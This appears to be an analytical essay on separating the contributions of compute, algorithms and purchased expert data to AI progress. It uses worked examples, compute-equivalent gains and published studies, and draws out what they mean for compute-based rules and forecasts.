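Suppose a developer trains this year's model with three times last year's compute, and it scores as well as last year's method would have with 12 times last year's compute. The standard calculation attributes the remaining factor of 4 (12 ÷ 3) to algorithms.

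But the developer also bought 20,000 expert tasks. A copy trained without them, using the same total compute, scores only what last year's method would have scored with six times the compute. The tasks therefore contributed a factor of 12 ÷ 6 = 2, which leaves a factor of 2 for algorithms.

| Source of the gain | Without a data term | With a data term |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3× (44%) | 3× (44%) |
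| Algorithms | 4× (56%) | 2× (28%) |
| Human data | – | 2× (28%) |
| Total | 12× | 12× |

(The percentages are shares of the total's logarithm, because the gains multiply.)

The division is harder when tasks and algorithms depend on each other, as they do in reinforcement learning. Suppose a new algorithm alone brings a 1.2-fold gain, new tasks alone bring a 1.5-fold gain, and together they bring a 4-fold gain. The tasks then account for a 1.5-fold gain if the developer adds them first and a 3.3-fold gain if it adds them last. Ho and colleagues handle this kind of dependence with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. In this example, the geometric averages are about 2.2 for the tasks and 1.8 for the algorithm.

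### Where the algorithmic gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared how different designs improved with scale.

They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which most language models now use. The other was training smaller models on more text for the same compute. Both help more as compute grows.

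That leaves a 6.5-fold gap, which better data might fill. But the gap is not an estimate of what data contributed, because Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment on datasets and extrapolated a long way from small models. Changing one measured difference in scaling by 25% can move their total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and the highest total would leave no gap.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from improvements in data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to more and better-chosen training data. He wants forecasts to treat compute, algorithms and data separately. To test his claim, he suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both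 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of that test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their highest compute budget, newer data brought a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs brought a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives 44, but changing both brought only about a 15-fold gain, so the separate figures can't simply be combined.

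The experiment supports Millidge's claim about data, at least for models trained with no more than a millionth of GPT-4o's estimated compute. It doesn't show what experts contributed. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web crawl, so the improvement came largely from better filtering. Developers do this filtering themselves, using engineers' time and compute, rather than buying it from vendors. A single term for data would combine filtering with purchased tasks and machine-made text, so human data needs its own term.

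Human data also goes mostly into post-training, which these experiments leave out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for the combined gains from better algorithms and data, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It adds that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

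### Expressing a data purchase as compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure of improvements made after pretraining, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C is improved, and a model without the improvement would need an estimated compute C′ to match its score, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

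One of their examples uses human labels for mathematics. People judged about 800,000 individual steps in models' solutions, and a second model learned from those judgements to choose the best solution. This worked about 8 percentage points better than learning from final answers alone. Using roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute had added 20 points, so

compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

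Davidson and colleagues leave out the cost of the labels. If each step took a minute to label and labellers earned $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training work, the labels would cost about $670,000. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so using eight times as much would cost another $350 million. The labels would cost far less, but they were only for mathematics, while extra pretraining compute improves a model at many things.

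The compute-equivalent gain from the same purchased data can also vary greatly between tests. For the human data behind InstructGPT, the gain was over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on a few language tests, but there was no gain on many others.

The same method works for Surge's 1,000 customer-support tasks, which raised a model's pass rate by 11.4 points in the same environment and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, then

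compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points from the tasks ÷ points from tenfold compute)

Nobody has published how much tenfold pretraining compute would add on these tests, so the table tries three values.

| Points from tenfold compute (assumed) | Gain in the same environment | Gain on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 14× | 4.8× |
| 5 | 190× | 23× |

The gains in the bottom row are large mainly because compute helps little there. They also combine the value of the tasks with the value of reinforcement learning itself. To isolate what the experts added, Surge would have to train another copy of the model with the same number of rollouts on free or generated tasks, and use that copy as the baseline.

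### Whether better environments will speed up progress

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt disagreed with people who expected AI to improve unusually fast once developers replaced poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so developers would need further improvements just to stay on trend. He also thought any extra effort on environments would probably come from other work that was nearly as useful.

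Several readers of the LessWrong copy of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* disagreed with its argument. One noted that Anthropic had taken about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots. By that standard, the reader argued, companies would not be doing reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027, and its main benefits were still to come. Another doubted that companies had found the best uses of their money, since they were short of people and of ways to test ideas. A third expected a sudden jump in how well AI uses computers once someone assembled the right dataset, such as 150,000 video games with a check on whether the AI had won.

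In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt says that several models beat his earlier forecasts and that he expects more progress in 2026 than in 2025. He points to larger training runs and better software around the models, and does not name improved environments as a main cause. His argument about environments could still be right, even though his forecast was too cautious.

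Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer at around the same time, so the timing can't show how much purchased tasks contributed.

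Even if Greenblatt is right that better environments are part of the trend, their contribution could be large. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 12-fold in a year, but it would have grown only sixfold if the developer had stopped buying new tasks. A steady trend may therefore depend on buying more human data every year.

*METR Time Horizons* overlooks the cost of human data in its account of AI progress in 2024 and 2025. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how long a person would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. The post considers a case in which this time doubles every 3.5 months for two years instead of every seven months, which makes it about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been. It calls the extra progress essentially free because compute costs were not growing faster than before. But developers' spending on human data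 rose from about $2.9 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025. Even if that spending didn't cause the speed-up, an account of what the progress cost should include it.

### Coding, mathematics and professional work

The missing term for data probably matters least in mathematics. Problems with checkable answers are cheap, and some models improved greatly after training on just one problem. Coding is probably in between. Developers buy many coding tasks, but they also get them from public code repositories, and a model can test and fix its own program as it works. According to one reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, large software jobs are also easy to split among many copies of a model, so strong results don't all come from training on similar tasks.

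In professional work, purchased data probably explains more of the gains, since models are still poor at writing the rubrics. Greenblatt finds that models' judgement improves more slowly in fields where developers do less reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, gives some support to the idea that models improve more where developers train them. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. However, the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a speed-up.

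The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Leaving out expert data may therefore cause only a small error in those measures but a large one in a forecast for law or medicine. Anyone who extends the coding trend to contract law assumes that developers will find enough good legal tasks to train on.

### Records that would allow an estimate

Adding a data term to the usual formula would not be enough to estimate the contribution of human data, because compute, algorithms and data purchases have all grown together. Ho and colleagues had trouble separating compute from algorithms for the same reason. Researchers would need records from developers, preferably for each field and each quarter.

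| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Spending on human data | The cost of the input |
| Accepted tasks, with pass rates on delivery | How many tasks the developer got, and how hard they were for its model |
| Expert hours | Whether higher spending bought more work or only dearer work |
| Training runs and rollouts per task | How to divide a task's cost among models |
| Scores with and without the data, at equal compute | How much the data helped |

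The last record is the most important because the others measure only the inputs to training, not its results. The best version would use Millidge's design, with four runs, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new tasks. A developer could do this for the reinforcement-learning stage alone, starting each run from the same pretrained model, which would cost much less than four complete training runs.

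Records of spending are the easiest to collect. Zhu and Kang recommend that organisations tracking the inputs to AI also track the cost of human data.

### Rules and forecasts based on compute

Some proposed AI rules would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Suppose two models fall just below the limit, and the developer of one buys expert chemistry tasks that bring a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In chemistry, that model now performs like one trained with nearly five times the limit, but the rule still applies to neither model.

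Davidson and colleagues found that improvements after pretraining typically added less than 1% to training compute. Reinforcement learning now uses much more, so a rule that counted all training compute would catch more of these cases, but it still wouldn't count the experts' work. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best improvements available and leaving a safety margin for later ones.

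A limit on data spending would not solve the problem by itself, because regulators would also need to know which field the data covers. A developer could spend $10 million on accounting tasks without making its model more dangerous, while a much smaller purchase in virology might be a serious concern.

Forecasts that leave out data have a similar weakness. If compute stopped growing in the earlier example, such a forecast would still predict a fourfold gain each year from algorithms. A forecast with a data term would predict a fourfold gain only if the developer kept buying useful new tasks, and a twofold gain if the developer stopped. Gundlach and colleagues warn that slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, since the biggest past improvements worked best at large scale. Epoch AI suggests that gains from better data may depend less on scale.

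The same distinction affects forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research. A forecaster who credits researchers with gains that came from lawyers' and doctors' work will overestimate how much replacing the researchers with AI would speed up progress. The developer would still have to wait for experts to write new tasks, unless its models could write equally good ones.
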